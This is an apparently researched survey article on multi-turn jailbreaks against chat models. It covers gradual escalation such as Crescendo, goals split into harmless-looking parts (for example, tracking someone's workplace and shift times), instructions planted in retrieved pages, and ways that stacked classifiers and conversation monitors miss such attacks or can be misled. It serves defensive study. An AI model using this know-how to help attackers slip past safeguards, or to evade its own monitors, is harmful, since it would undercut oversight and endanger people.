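# Process-level threats to language models during multi-turn conversation

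## How a chat model reads a conversation, and where its safeguards act

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer people's messages. The result is a chat model, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and add filters and monitors in case that training fails. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to help with something its safety training should make it refuse.

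Some jailbreaks consist of one carefully built message, while others need a whole conversation in which every message may look innocent. The second kind is an example of a process-level threat, meaning a threat whose effect depends on the course of the conversation rather than on any single message. Knowing what a chat model receives each time the user sends a message makes it easier to understand why the course of the conversation matters.

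### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. Between turns a chat model normally keeps no hidden memory of what has passed. The software around it sends the whole transcript back with the new message at the end, and the model reads all of it again before it writes a word. Anthropic, in *Using the Messages API*, instructs developers to send the full conversation history with each request, because the interface is stateless by default. OpenAI, in *Conversation state*, describes requests to its own models as independent in the same way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, put the arrangement into two short formulas:

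$$r_t = M(H_{t-1} \oplus p_t), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(p_t, r_t)\}$$

Here $p_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, $M$ is the model, and $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation history (the text of all earlier turns). The sign $\oplus$ joins one text to the end of another. The second formula adds the new message and reply to the history for the next turn.

The model's earlier replies become part of its input, along with the user's messages, and can influence its next reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues observed, for instance, that refusals left in the history can reinforce later refusals. The model also has no private record to check the transcript against. Anthropic points out that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, since a developer can write them.

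There are exceptions. OpenAI can store a conversation on its own servers, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which hold a conversation until five minutes after the last request, so that the developer sends only what is new. The model still reads the earlier text, and OpenAI bills all of it in a stored chain of replies as input. Length matters more, because a context window limits how much text one request can hold. Software may therefore cut or summarise the oldest part of a long conversation, and the model can no longer read whatever is dropped.

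The model forms an interpretive state from the transcript, which is its current interpretation of the user, the purpose of the conversation and its own role. Nobody can observe this state directly. Li, Zhang and colleagues treat it as an analytical construct and use the conversation history as an observable proxy for it.

Earlier turns can change how a model should answer a message. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe for eight people at turn 1. At turn 2 the user mentions that one of the guests has a severe nut allergy, and the model promises to keep nuts out of the cake. Turns 3 and 4 cover tin sizes and icing. At turn 5 the user asks whether ground almonds would do instead of flour. Taken alone, the question could be answered with a yes and a note about the texture, but after $H_4$ it calls for a warning. Both $p_5$ and a reply of "yes, use the same weight" would look harmless on their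 own, and are dangerous only in combination with turn 2. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* makes this point about more serious matters, noting that a single message may seem harmless while the pattern of a long conversation, or of several conversations, suggests something worse.

### How training teaches refusal

Developers begin with a written policy on what the model should not help with. They collect requests that the policy allows and requests that it forbids, pair each with a helpful answer or a refusal accordingly, and train the model to produce similar responses. Often, in a further stage, a person or another program compares two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and training makes that kind of response more likely. The model learns a tendency to respond in these ways, which is strong in situations that resemble the training examples and less certain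 elsewhere.

Early refusal training relied on a yes-or-no judgement about the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a successor, adopted by OpenAI with GPT-5, that judges the model's output instead of the user's intent. Training penalises unsafe replies in proportion to their severity and rewards helpful ones, so the model can give a partial or general answer where it would once have refused outright. This should suit conversations better, since a user's intent may never show in any one message. It is not a complete solution, because an output can also look harmless on its own, as the almond reply does.

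In much of the published work, both the training examples and the tests are single requests, partly because developers can write examples for only a tiny fraction of possible conversations. A thousand possible messages make a million ordered pairs and a billion sequences of three. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, models with single-turn safety training looked very safe in single-turn tests but did badly in live multi-turn conversations. Training on conversations improved safety in both settings. *TRACE* (2026), which still trains on single requests with a better and a worse response to each, cites two benchmarks as confirming that safety at each turn does not guarantee safety over the whole conversation.

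The shortage of multi-turn data extends beyond safety. *TurnWise* (2026) reports a gap between single-turn and multi-turn data in the published training recipes for open models, and treats conversational ability as a separate skill that single-turn tests don't measure. Adding synthetic conversations to the training data significantly narrowed the performance gap.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly name a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. By May 2026, the company had trained ChatGPT on warning signs that emerge over a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive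 conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it does not give the starting rates.

### Where the safeguards act

Trained refusal is only one layer. Developers add content filters, which are separate classifiers that block text they judge to fall in a forbidden category. The simplest arrangement is static filtering, where the filter judges each message or reply alone, by a fixed rule, without the history. An exchange classifier judges the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it. A conversation monitor keeps or recomputes an estimate of risk over the whole conversation and can step in at any turn. Real filters look for things like weapons and malware, but if one were looking out for allergens, the baking conversation would come out like this:

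| Safeguard | When it acts | What it has to go on | The almond question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | While the model writes | The history as sent, plus the new message | Can catch it, if the training holds at turn 5 |
| Static filter on inputs | Before the reply | The new message | Passes it |
| Static filter on outputs | During or after the reply | The reply | Passes it |
| Exchange classifier | During or after the reply | The reply and the conversation before it | Can catch it |
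| Conversation monitor | At any turn | The whole conversation, with an estimate of risk | Can catch it, and could raise its estimate from turn 2 |
| Account review | Afterwards | Warnings from many conversations on one account | Too late for this cake |

*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, sorts monitors by observation scope, meaning whether a safeguard can see one turn, one whole conversation, or several linked conversations. Scope limits what a monitor can catch, so a static filter, however accurate, would still pass the almond question, because what makes the question dangerous isn't in the text the filter receives.

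Deployed systems stack several of these layers, and the user can't always tell which one acted. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes refusals that Claude writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text, from those that a classifier imposes while the reply is streaming. The classifiers on current Claude models can decline a request before any output or partway through, and they usually name a policy area such as cyber or biological harm. They can also block legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that benign security work and useful life-sciences research can trigger them. After a classifier refuses, the developer has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the history. Otherwise the refusals continue, because the transcript is sent again with every later request and still contains that turn.

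OpenAI names three layers of safeguards in *Path to Astra* (2026): trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives details for its September 2026 model. In higher-risk uses, one set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply while a second check decides whether to block it. In all conversations, a fast classifier picks out text on biology or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower model, which reasons about whether the reply breaks policy. Accounts that trigger enough warnings may face automated or human review, and then a stricter configuration, a suspension or a ban.

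Safeguard coverage depends on technical setup as much as on policy. Astra also has a monitor that checks whether the model is acting beyond its instructions and can pause a conversation. But some developers send requests without a lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI still checks these requests individually, but it cannot link them or pause the conversation automatically. ChatGPT, by contrast, now carries some information between conversations. In rare high-risk cases, a separate model writes a short factual note about earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.

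### How testers measure failure

A test of these defences usually starts from a list of harmful goals that the model should refuse to help with, and a common source is the public collection HarmBench. A person or an attacking program pursues each goal, and a judge, often another language model, decides whether the model gave the harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of goals for which the attack is judged to have succeeded. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o score every reply from 1 to 5 and counted an attack as successful only if some reply scored 5 within the permitted number of turns.

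A judge of this kind has an easier task than a deployed monitor because it is given the goal and only has to compare the output with it. The monitor has to work out from the conversation whether there is a harmful goal at all. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues define the two separately, perhaps for this reason. A judge's success at spotting harm in a finished test is weak evidence that a monitor would have caught it live.

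The rate also means little without the number of attempts allowed. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker with fifteen attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. Two reports on the same model could therefore give rates of 5% and 54%. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and some goals are much harder than others, so the success rate over multiple attempts has to be measured. In its multi-turn tests, OpenAI counts Astra as successful against a budget of $n$ attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. The company runs these tests without the production safeguards, so they measure only the model and not the full deployed system.

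Scores also depend on what the tester counts. For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. A conversation with one bad reply in twenty scores 95% on that measure, but would fail a test that required every reply to comply. The choice of test prompts can affect a score just as much. On one fixed set of biological jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8%, but attacking programs had written those prompts specifically to beat earlier models.

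Both kinds of caution apply to the studies that first drew attention to the problem. In 2024 Russinovich and colleagues published Crescendo, a method of gradual escalation over several turns. In a later comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded on 46% to 62% of goals across four models of that period. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, published by Li, Han and colleagues the same year, reports how experienced human testers fared against four defences, all built on the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with no separate filters. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 HarmBench goals, for at most 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and a GPT-4o judge checked the successes. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of goals against three of the defences and on 51.7% against the fourth. The team also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences.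 Together, the six attacks succeeded on 10% of goals or less against two of these defences and on 68.3% against the third, where the human testers' rate was only about twenty points higher. The team cautions against comparing the human and automated figures too closely, because the set-ups differed. None of the models tested in these studies is current. The later comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Anthropic's documentation now lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI reports that Astra resists multi-turn attackers better than its earlier models did, including attackers quite different from those in its training.

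## What counts as a process-level threat

Defining a process-level threat by its dependence on the course of the conversation is not much use unless that dependence can be checked. A bad reply at turn 12 may depend entirely on the eleven turns before it, or not at all. The obvious check is to change the earlier turns and see whether the outcome changes too.

### The counterfactual test

To test whether a threat is process-level, a tester changes the conversation history, keeps the user's last message the same, and has the model answer again. If the model behaves badly after the original history but properly after the altered one, the threat is process-level. If it behaves just as badly with no history, the last message alone is enough to cause the failure, however long the conversation was.

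Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of replies proves little and the tester has to compare rates. Write $q(H, p)$ for the probability that the reply to message $p$ after history $H$ is unsafe, and $H'$ for the altered history. The effect of the history is then

$$\Delta = q(H, p) - q(H', p)$$

and a process-level threat shows up as a $\Delta$ well above zero.

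"Unsafe" here has to mean unsafe given the conversation history. In the baking conversation, a model that ignores the history could approve the almonds whether or not the transcript mentions the allergy, and only the consequences for the guest would differ. A history can therefore cause harm either by changing the reply or by changing what a safe reply would be while the model's reply stays the same. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) contains 195 everyday conversations built around the second kind of failure, such as preparing salad on a board that held raw chicken two turns earlier. Testers can tell which kind has occurred by comparing the wording and safety of replies with and without the relevant history.

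Deleting the history is a crude edit, because a last message like "now do the same for the other one" makes no sense without it. Reordering keeps every word, so any improvement must come from the order. Replacement can change just one part of the history. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". Because this also shortened the transcript, they tried a second version that repeated the word to the original length. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the two versions raised scores by almost the same amount (0.069 and 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1), which suggests that length was not the cause. For one model, they also replayed some conversations unedited, since generating the replies again can change the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues applied deletion, reordering and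 replacement to jailbreak conversations, and compliance with the unchanged last request fell.

Li, Li and colleagues state that this kind of replay is inherently limited because it reuses the messages the user actually sent. A real user who had received different replies might have written something else. The test measures how the model responds to a transcript and doesn't show how the conversation would have gone.

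Editing one turn at a time can also miss a real effect. If the user mentions the allergy at turn 2 and again at turn 4, deleting either mention leaves the warning in place, so each looks irrelevant. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, replaced single turns and passages with neutral text in conversations that had ended in unsafe replies. In 632 of 1,217 conversations, they found a passage whose replacement cut the unsafe score by at least 0.40. In 579, they found no passage that met even their weaker threshold of 0.25. Some of those 579 may not have been unsafe to begin with, since two human annotators both confirmed the harm in only 41.9% of such conversations in the held-out sample, compared with 84.2% of those with a strongly supported passage. Still, finding no effect from single edits does not show that the history as a whole had no effect.

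The reverse test keeps the history and rewrites the last message. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a test that took the simulated user's message just before a worrying reply and replaced it with a calmer message. A conversation can pass both tests, because a bad reply may require both the history and the last message.

### Cause and visibility

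Other definitions start from what a safeguard could see. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define "conversational risk accumulation" by three conditions on a conversation $S$ with turns $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

$$y(S) = 1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \ge \theta$$

A conversation is a case of risk accumulation if it breaks a policy as a whole ($y = 1$), a risk score $g$ that sees one turn at a time stays below its threshold $\tau$ throughout, and some score $G$ that also sees the history reaches its threshold $\theta$ at least once. This definition is useful for choosing a filter, but it makes the class depend on the filter, because a conversation no longer qualifies once someone builds a better $g$ that flags one of its turns.

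Suppose that late in a long conversation a user openly asks for something forbidden, and the model agrees although it would have refused at turn 1. The history caused the failure, so the counterfactual test comes out positive. But a static input filter could catch the request, and under Mishra and colleagues' definition no risk accumulation has occurred. Whether the history caused the failure is a separate question from whether a static filter could catch the request, which determines if the developer needs a new kind of safeguard.

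*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a violation as a property of the ordered record of a conversation, and expresses forbidden patterns in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. The formula $\mathbf{F}(a \wedge \mathbf{X}b)$ is true if $a$ holds at some turn and $b$ holds at the next. If $a$ is "the user sets out a harmful aim" and $b$ is "the model gives substantive help", the formula is true only when the help comes on the turn right after the aim. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that a monitor for a self-driving car can start from traffic law, whereas nobody had written down which conversational patterns amount to a jailbreak. They wrote ten rules, four about a single turn and six about neighbouring turns. Every rule requires substantive help from the model, so a harmful request alone never counts as a violation.

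These rules represent older history only through summary facts, such as whether an aim from earlier in the conversation is still active. A program has to extract those facts from ordinary language before it can apply the rules, so although the formula is exact, much of the difficulty is in deciding when $a$ is true.

### Four things under one name

Researchers use "multi-turn" for at least four different things.

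In a **changed reading**, the conversation changes how the model interprets later messages. For example, after a long discussion of a novel, a model may treat a request as fiction when it would have taken the same request literally at the start. The counterfactual test fits this case best. A safeguard usually needs the whole conversation to detect the change, but the result can be easier to spot because the final reply may be openly harmful.

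A user can also **split a goal into harmless-looking parts**. Someone who wants to find a person against their will might ask where the person works, then which train line serves the office, then when the shift ends. The model's view of the user need not change, and it might give the same answers if each question came in a fresh conversation. The counterfactual test can therefore come out negative for every message, even though the answers are dangerous together. A better test combines the parts into one request and checks whether the model refuses it. The observation scope has to cover all the parts, so it must include several linked conversations if the user has spread the parts across them.

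**Repeated attempts** need no change of state either. *TRACE* includes a simple bound on how small risks add up:

$$\Pr[\text{any unsafe reply in } T \text{ turns}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[\text{unsafe reply at turn } t]$$

The chance of at least one failure in a conversation can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn, even when one turn influences the next. If the chance is 1% at each of 20 turns, the total is at most 20%. Longer conversations can therefore fail more often even if the model is no worse at turn 20 than at turn 1. To check whether the conversation history changed how the model reads a request, a tester can make the same number of attempts in fresh conversations. If they succeed as often, the history contributed nothing. When a user rewords a request after each refusal, the learning happens on the user's side. Strictly speaking, pure repetition is therefore not a process-level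 threat, though it produces many of the same statistics.

**Unintended drift**, unlike the other three, has no attacker. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, raises the concern that unsupported premises can build up from turn to turn until the model fails in a way that single-turn tests may not reveal. The mechanism may be the same as in a deliberately changed reading, but a monitor searching for a harmful goal will find none.

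| Kind | Does the interpretive state change? | Telling comparison | Scope that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed reading | Yes | Same last message, altered history | One whole conversation; sometimes one turn, if the last request or reply is openly harmful |
| Goal spread over parts | Not necessarily | All the parts in one request | Every conversation that holds a part |
| Repeated attempts | Not necessarily | As many attempts in fresh conversations | One turn, if each attempt is openly forbidden; more to see the pattern |
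| Unintended drift | Yes | Same last message, altered history | Usually one whole conversation; several, if the drift carries over |

The rows can overlap. In the same conversation, a person can spread a goal over several turns, rephrase the parts that fail, and change how the model interprets the conversation.

### Two published classifications

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort their 45 attack methods by how the attacker organises the harmful intent. Mishra and colleagues list five ways in which risk accumulates. Neither list follows the four-way division exactly:

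| Published type | What it involves | Nearest of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| *Li, Wulianghai and colleagues* | | |
| Dialogue escalation | Earlier turns make a later request seem acceptable, or gather the pieces of a goal | Changed reading, or goal spread over parts |
| Strategy refinement | The attacker plans or revises a route to a goal that usually stays fixed | Repeated attempts, often with a changed reading |
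| Trajectory branching | The attacker explores related conversations and uses results from some to guide others | Repeated attempts |
| Session splitting | Separate conversations each handle a part, and the attacker combines the answers | Goal spread over parts |
| *Mishra and colleagues* | | |
| Fragmentation | Harmless-looking questions add up to forbidden know-how | Goal spread over parts |
| Behavioural conditioning | Pressure and reframing gradually make the model more compliant | Changed reading |
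| Aggregation leakage | Minor disclosures combine into a sensitive one | Goal spread over parts, if there is a goal |
| Intent drift | The purpose of the conversation moves from harmless to harmful in small steps | Changed reading, possibly unintended |
| Context poisoning | Misleading content in the history biases later replies | Changed reading |

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues organise their scheme around the attacker's plan, so it excludes unintended drift. They also distinguish a multi-turn jailbreak from simple repetition of a request, but their category of dialogue escalation includes both changing the model's interpretation and dividing up a task. These need different defences, because a model that kept its original interpretation throughout would resist attempts to change it but might still answer every part of a divided task.

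Most of the methods they surveyed combine several types, with 33 of the 45 carrying more than one label. Escalation appears in 40 methods, strategy refinement in 32, branching in 8 and session splitting in 3. They also coded the smallest observation scope that would expose the harmful intent: a single turn for 6 methods, one conversation for 28, and linked conversations or branches for 11. A multi-turn attack therefore usually needs a multi-turn defence, but not always. These codes are judgements about how the attacks work, not results from testing safeguards. Two reviewers independently assigned the type labels, agreed on 40 methods and settled the other five by discussion.

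Mishra and colleagues come closer to describing what happens inside a conversation. Their "intent drift" refers to a change in the purpose of the conversation, whereas drift elsewhere usually means a change in the model. Either change can happen without the other. Aggregation leakage has an older parallel in database privacy, where researchers have long known that individually harmless records can identify a person when combined.

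They offer the five types as a starting point and leave open whether the types can overlap. The evidence for the types is uneven, because the first release of their test collection contains conversations only for fragmentation, conditioning and aggregation. An extended release adds two families, one that sets up a persona and one that pads the history with distractions. Conversations for intent drift and context poisoning are still to come.

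*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) divides these threats more finely, into ten mechanisms, and crosses them with ten subject areas to make 100 four-turn conversations. One mechanism is a pronoun that refers back to risky content from an earlier turn. Another is emotional pressure that builds up in a relationship. A third is a change in consent, authority or health that alters an earlier judgement. It fits awkwardly into any list of attacks because such changes can also be genuine.

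### Cases at the boundary

A user can put an entire invented conversation in a single message. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues exclude such prompts from their survey, which makes sense because a static filter can read everything relevant in that one message. The model, however, may respond to an invented conversation much as it would to a real one. When Deng and colleagues merged all the user messages and images of each everyday conversation into one request, the average share of safe outcomes across 16 models fell only from 57.4% to 56.2%, though changes for individual models ranged from a 10.8-point drop to a 6.5-point rise. Merging also removed the model's own intermediate replies, so the test did not isolate the effect of turn boundaries. An invented conversation can therefore plausibly produce the same interpretive state as a real one without being a process-level threat. A fabricated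 history that a developer submits as separate messages is harder to classify, because a filter that checks only the newest message would miss it.

**Instructions planted in a retrieved document.** A model that searches the web may read a page where an attacker has hidden instructions. The user is innocent, and the attacker never joins the conversation. *StepSafe* (2026) calls the underlying error "instruction trust", in which untrusted instructions gain authority they should not have. If the model obeys at once, a check on the document could catch the problem in the same turn. But if the text stays in the history and affects a reply five turns later, the counterfactual test will trace the failure to the history, and a safeguard that checks only the latest exchange will miss the source. Mishra and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "context poisoning" only for content whose influence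 persists.

A misleading note stored in memory from an earlier conversation can change how the model interprets a new one before the user has typed anything, so a tester has to count the note as part of $H$ and try removing it. A monitor that can read the note but not the earlier conversation can detect the note's influence but not how it arose. To trace that, the monitor would also need to observe the earlier conversation, where the process began.

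Honest new context should change a model's answer when it bears on the question, and Deng and colleagues ran something close to the counterfactual test on such changes. They wrote two versions of each of 60 everyday cases, editing one earlier user message so that a risk was either present or absent. The last request, the images and the model's earlier replies stayed the same. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 metres of clearance and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. Four models answered each version three times, and Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four, classified the replies. The models supported the user's plan in 3% to 17% of trials when the risk was present and in 71% to 85% when it was absent.

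Here the conversation history changed the model's behavior a great deal, mostly for the better. A model that gave the same answer about both vehicles would be more consistent but less safe. History can also rightly make a model less cautious, as when a user explains a request that looked suspicious. A safeguard that treated every drop in caution as an attack would often penalize users for explaining themselves. Monitoring the model's internal activity doesn't remove this difficulty. Li, Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also show low activity along the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that is strong when a model is about to refuse.

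The counterfactual test can show that a user's explanation changed the answer, but not whether the explanation was true. A pharmacist and someone pretending to be one can send identical messages about dangerous doses, and the model's interpretive state will change in the same way for both. Whether that change is a fault depends on how much harm the answer would do if the explanation were false, and on how much a refusal would hurt an honest user.

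## The case for guarding the state of the conversation

A static filter has to give the same verdict on the last message in both versions of the low-garage conversation, although only one of the two vehicles fits. People who want safeguards to track the state of the conversation base their case on this limitation. Mishra and colleagues write, "The danger is not in any single exchange. It is in the path." On this view, even an accurate check on isolated messages measures the wrong thing.

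### The state-space picture

Li, Zhang and colleagues borrow their picture from the mathematics of systems that change over time. They write $z_t$ for the model's interpretive state at turn $t$ and treat all possible states as points in a space. A boundary divides the space into a region where the model refuses and a region where it complies. The conversation history moves the state from one point to the next:

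$$z_0 \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_T$$

A blunt harmful request usually leaves the model's state deep in the region where it refuses. The central hypothesis is that a series of turns can move the state in a consistent direction and out of that region, without relying on any single hostile message.

$z_t$ is an analytical device, not a variable stored inside the model. Software often keeps some intermediate results between turns to avoid recomputing them, but the earlier text fully determines those results.

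A monitor, on the other hand, can store a state of its own. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, trained a network $f$ that updates a list of numbers $x_k$ after each user message:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad x_0 = 0$$

Here $u_k$ is a numerical summary of the message at turn $k$. The network was trained so that $x_k$ would help predict the model's replies, but $x_k$ is still an estimate of the conversation's state made from outside the model.

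Their most useful idea is a distinction between a reply that is safe now and a reply that also keeps later turns safe. A reply can be harmless in itself and still leave the conversation at a point where some plausible next message would draw out an unsafe answer. To detect such points they define a barrier function:

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} h(x, u) + \eta$$

The function $h$ is negative when a safe reply looks more likely than an unsafe one, $U_{k-1}$ is the set of messages the user might plausibly send next, and $\eta$ is a safety margin. The state counts as safe only if $\phi_k(x)$ is below zero, which means even the worst plausible message would probably get a safe reply.

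Nobody can list every plausible message. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this, and train on the assumption that the attack messages in their data are the worst available at each turn. Their mathematical guarantee therefore depends on that assumption and on how well $f$ imitates real conversations. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) uses a similar geometry, in which the safety margin is the distance between the current state and the unsafe region.

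Researchers don't always use "state" to mean the same thing. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) treats the user's relationship with the system as the hidden state, and defines safety as keeping a low probability that this relationship reaches a harmful stage within a set number of turns. A monitor built to detect changes in the model's interpretation could miss this kind of harm, because a user can become unhealthily attached to a model whose behaviour never changes.

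A running estimate of the conversation's state can add only limited information. The model's reply depends only on the transcript and the new message, so the transcript is a complete description of the state. A classifier that reads all of it could in principle work out anything the estimate contains. The estimate holds extra information only when the safeguard can no longer read the earlier text, because software has cut it or because it belongs to another conversation. Otherwise its advantages are practical, such as requiring less computation and providing a figure to act on at every turn.

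### Context as evidence

The state-space picture doesn't explain why innocent-looking turns should move the state at all. One explanation is that the model treats the conversation as evidence about what the user wants. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine such evidence. If the turns are independent once the user's purpose is fixed, then

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ turns} = \text{odds from the request alone} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{turn } i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{turn } i \mid \text{innocent})}$$

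The following numbers are invented for illustration. Judged on its own, a request has 4 to 1 odds of being harmful. Each of the four turns before it is twice as likely to come from an innocent user as from a harmful one, so each halves those odds.

| Earlier turns counted | Odds, harmful to innocent | Probability of a harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
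| 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A model that refuses whenever harm seems more likely than not would refuse the request on its own but answer it after the four turns, even though none of the turns contains a forbidden word.

The same update is correct when the user is honest. Imagine 1,000 people who want to send the request, 800 with a harmful purpose and 200 with an innocent one. All the innocent people would naturally send each of the four earlier turns, but at each turn only half of the remaining harmful people would. The harmful group shrinks from 800 to 400, 200, 100 and then 50. That leaves 250 people with identical transcripts, 50 of whom have a harmful purpose, so 20% is the right estimate of the chance that any one of them does.

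The arithmetic goes wrong only if the ratios are wrong. Suppose the harmful users have learned what innocent users usually say, and all 800 send the four turns. The turns are then no evidence, and the true odds stay at 4 to 1. A model that still halves the odds each time will estimate the risk at 20% instead of 80%. Repetition causes a milder version of the same error. If all four turns make the same claim about the user's job, only the first should count, and the odds should fall no further than 2 to 1.

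A monitor that weighs the evidence as the model does will also arrive at 20%, however carefully it tracks the state. To avoid this, it has to weigh the evidence differently, perhaps by discounting claims that anyone could type. If such claims could halve the odds only once, its estimate would stop at 67%, but it would wrongly flag 200 honest people in the first version of the example. At a 20% risk, refusing is better on average only if helping a harmful user does more than four times as much harm as helping an honest one does good.

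Researchers have tested whether models behave in roughly this way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave small models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a particular personality, and measured how likely the next answer was to fit it too. Their formula, leaving out a term for direct changes to the model's internal activity, is

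$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ reflects the model's initial leaning, $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose force. The full formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results held out from the fitting.

The worked example above corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, where every turn counts in full. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four turns would count only as much as two full turns and bring the odds to even, and it would take sixteen turns to reach 1 to 4. The formula also explains how behaviour can change suddenly while evidence builds up smoothly, because a probability moves fastest when the odds are close to even. But a single very informative turn could also cause a sudden change, so the suddenness alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

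The experiment differs considerably from a real conversation. Bigelow and colleagues considered only two alternatives at a time, used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found that the formula fitted average behaviour better than individual results. The experiment's examples also concerned which character the model should play, whereas the worked example concerns who the user is.

An earlier study supports the case for monitoring as well as training. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but did not change how readily examples in the context brought it back. In terms of the worked example, training changed the starting odds but not the ratios, so enough context could undo its effect. The study tested only one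 small model from 2024, though, and later training methods may do better.

A Bayesian curve that fits a model's results well doesn't prove that the model is doing Bayesian inference. On small models trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic curve fitted the full range of results slightly better than their Bayesian curve, though the Bayesian curve was better at predicting the remaining results from the first 5%. Li, Zhang and colleagues offer a Bayesian interpretation as a way of understanding their own findings and don't assume that models explicitly calculate this way.

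### What would change in practice

If safety depends on how a conversation unfolds, testers need to score whole conversations and record when each one went wrong and when the safeguard detected it. These tests are easy to build badly. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, a collection of 1,800 conversations, and found that every conversation labelled as building up risk gradually had three user messages, while every other one had a single message, so a detector could get a perfect score just by counting messages. In their own first collection, every conversation has eight turns, and each risky one is matched to a harmless one on the same topic.

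Supporters of this view also want safeguards to act before the model gives a harmful reply. *One Turn Too Late* defines the target as the earliest turn at which delivering the planned reply would give the user enough to cause harm. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), the detector raises an alert as soon as a risk score passes a threshold, and detectors are scored on speed as well as accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues would begin even earlier, by checking the first one or two turns for a suspicious framing. They would then look inside the model for falling activity along the refusal direction together with growing influence from the role the user has set up.

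However, there is the least evidence at the start of a conversation, and a real pharmacist may well open by mentioning their job, so refusing at that point would be a poor response. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) has milder options, such as asking about the user's purpose, limiting what the answer contains and steering towards a different goal.

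The last requirement is that an estimate of risk should carry over from turn to turn. In Bayesian terms, the odds at the end of one turn become the starting odds for the next. *TRACE* comes close to this, but it assesses the transcript afresh before each reply and doesn't multiply odds. The model sets out the best case for an innocent reading of the user and the best case for a hostile one, scores the plausibility of each from 1 to 10, and then gives an overall risk score from 1 to 5. That score determines whether it answers, answers cautiously or declines.

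An estimate carried from turn to turn can preserve a suspicion after the text that caused it is gone. It can also preserve a mistake, so an honest user misjudged at turn 3 would start turn 4 at a disadvantage. The monitor must therefore let later evidence lower the estimate as well as raise it, although an attacker would try to exploit any way of lowering it.

### Whether a long story uses up a safety budget

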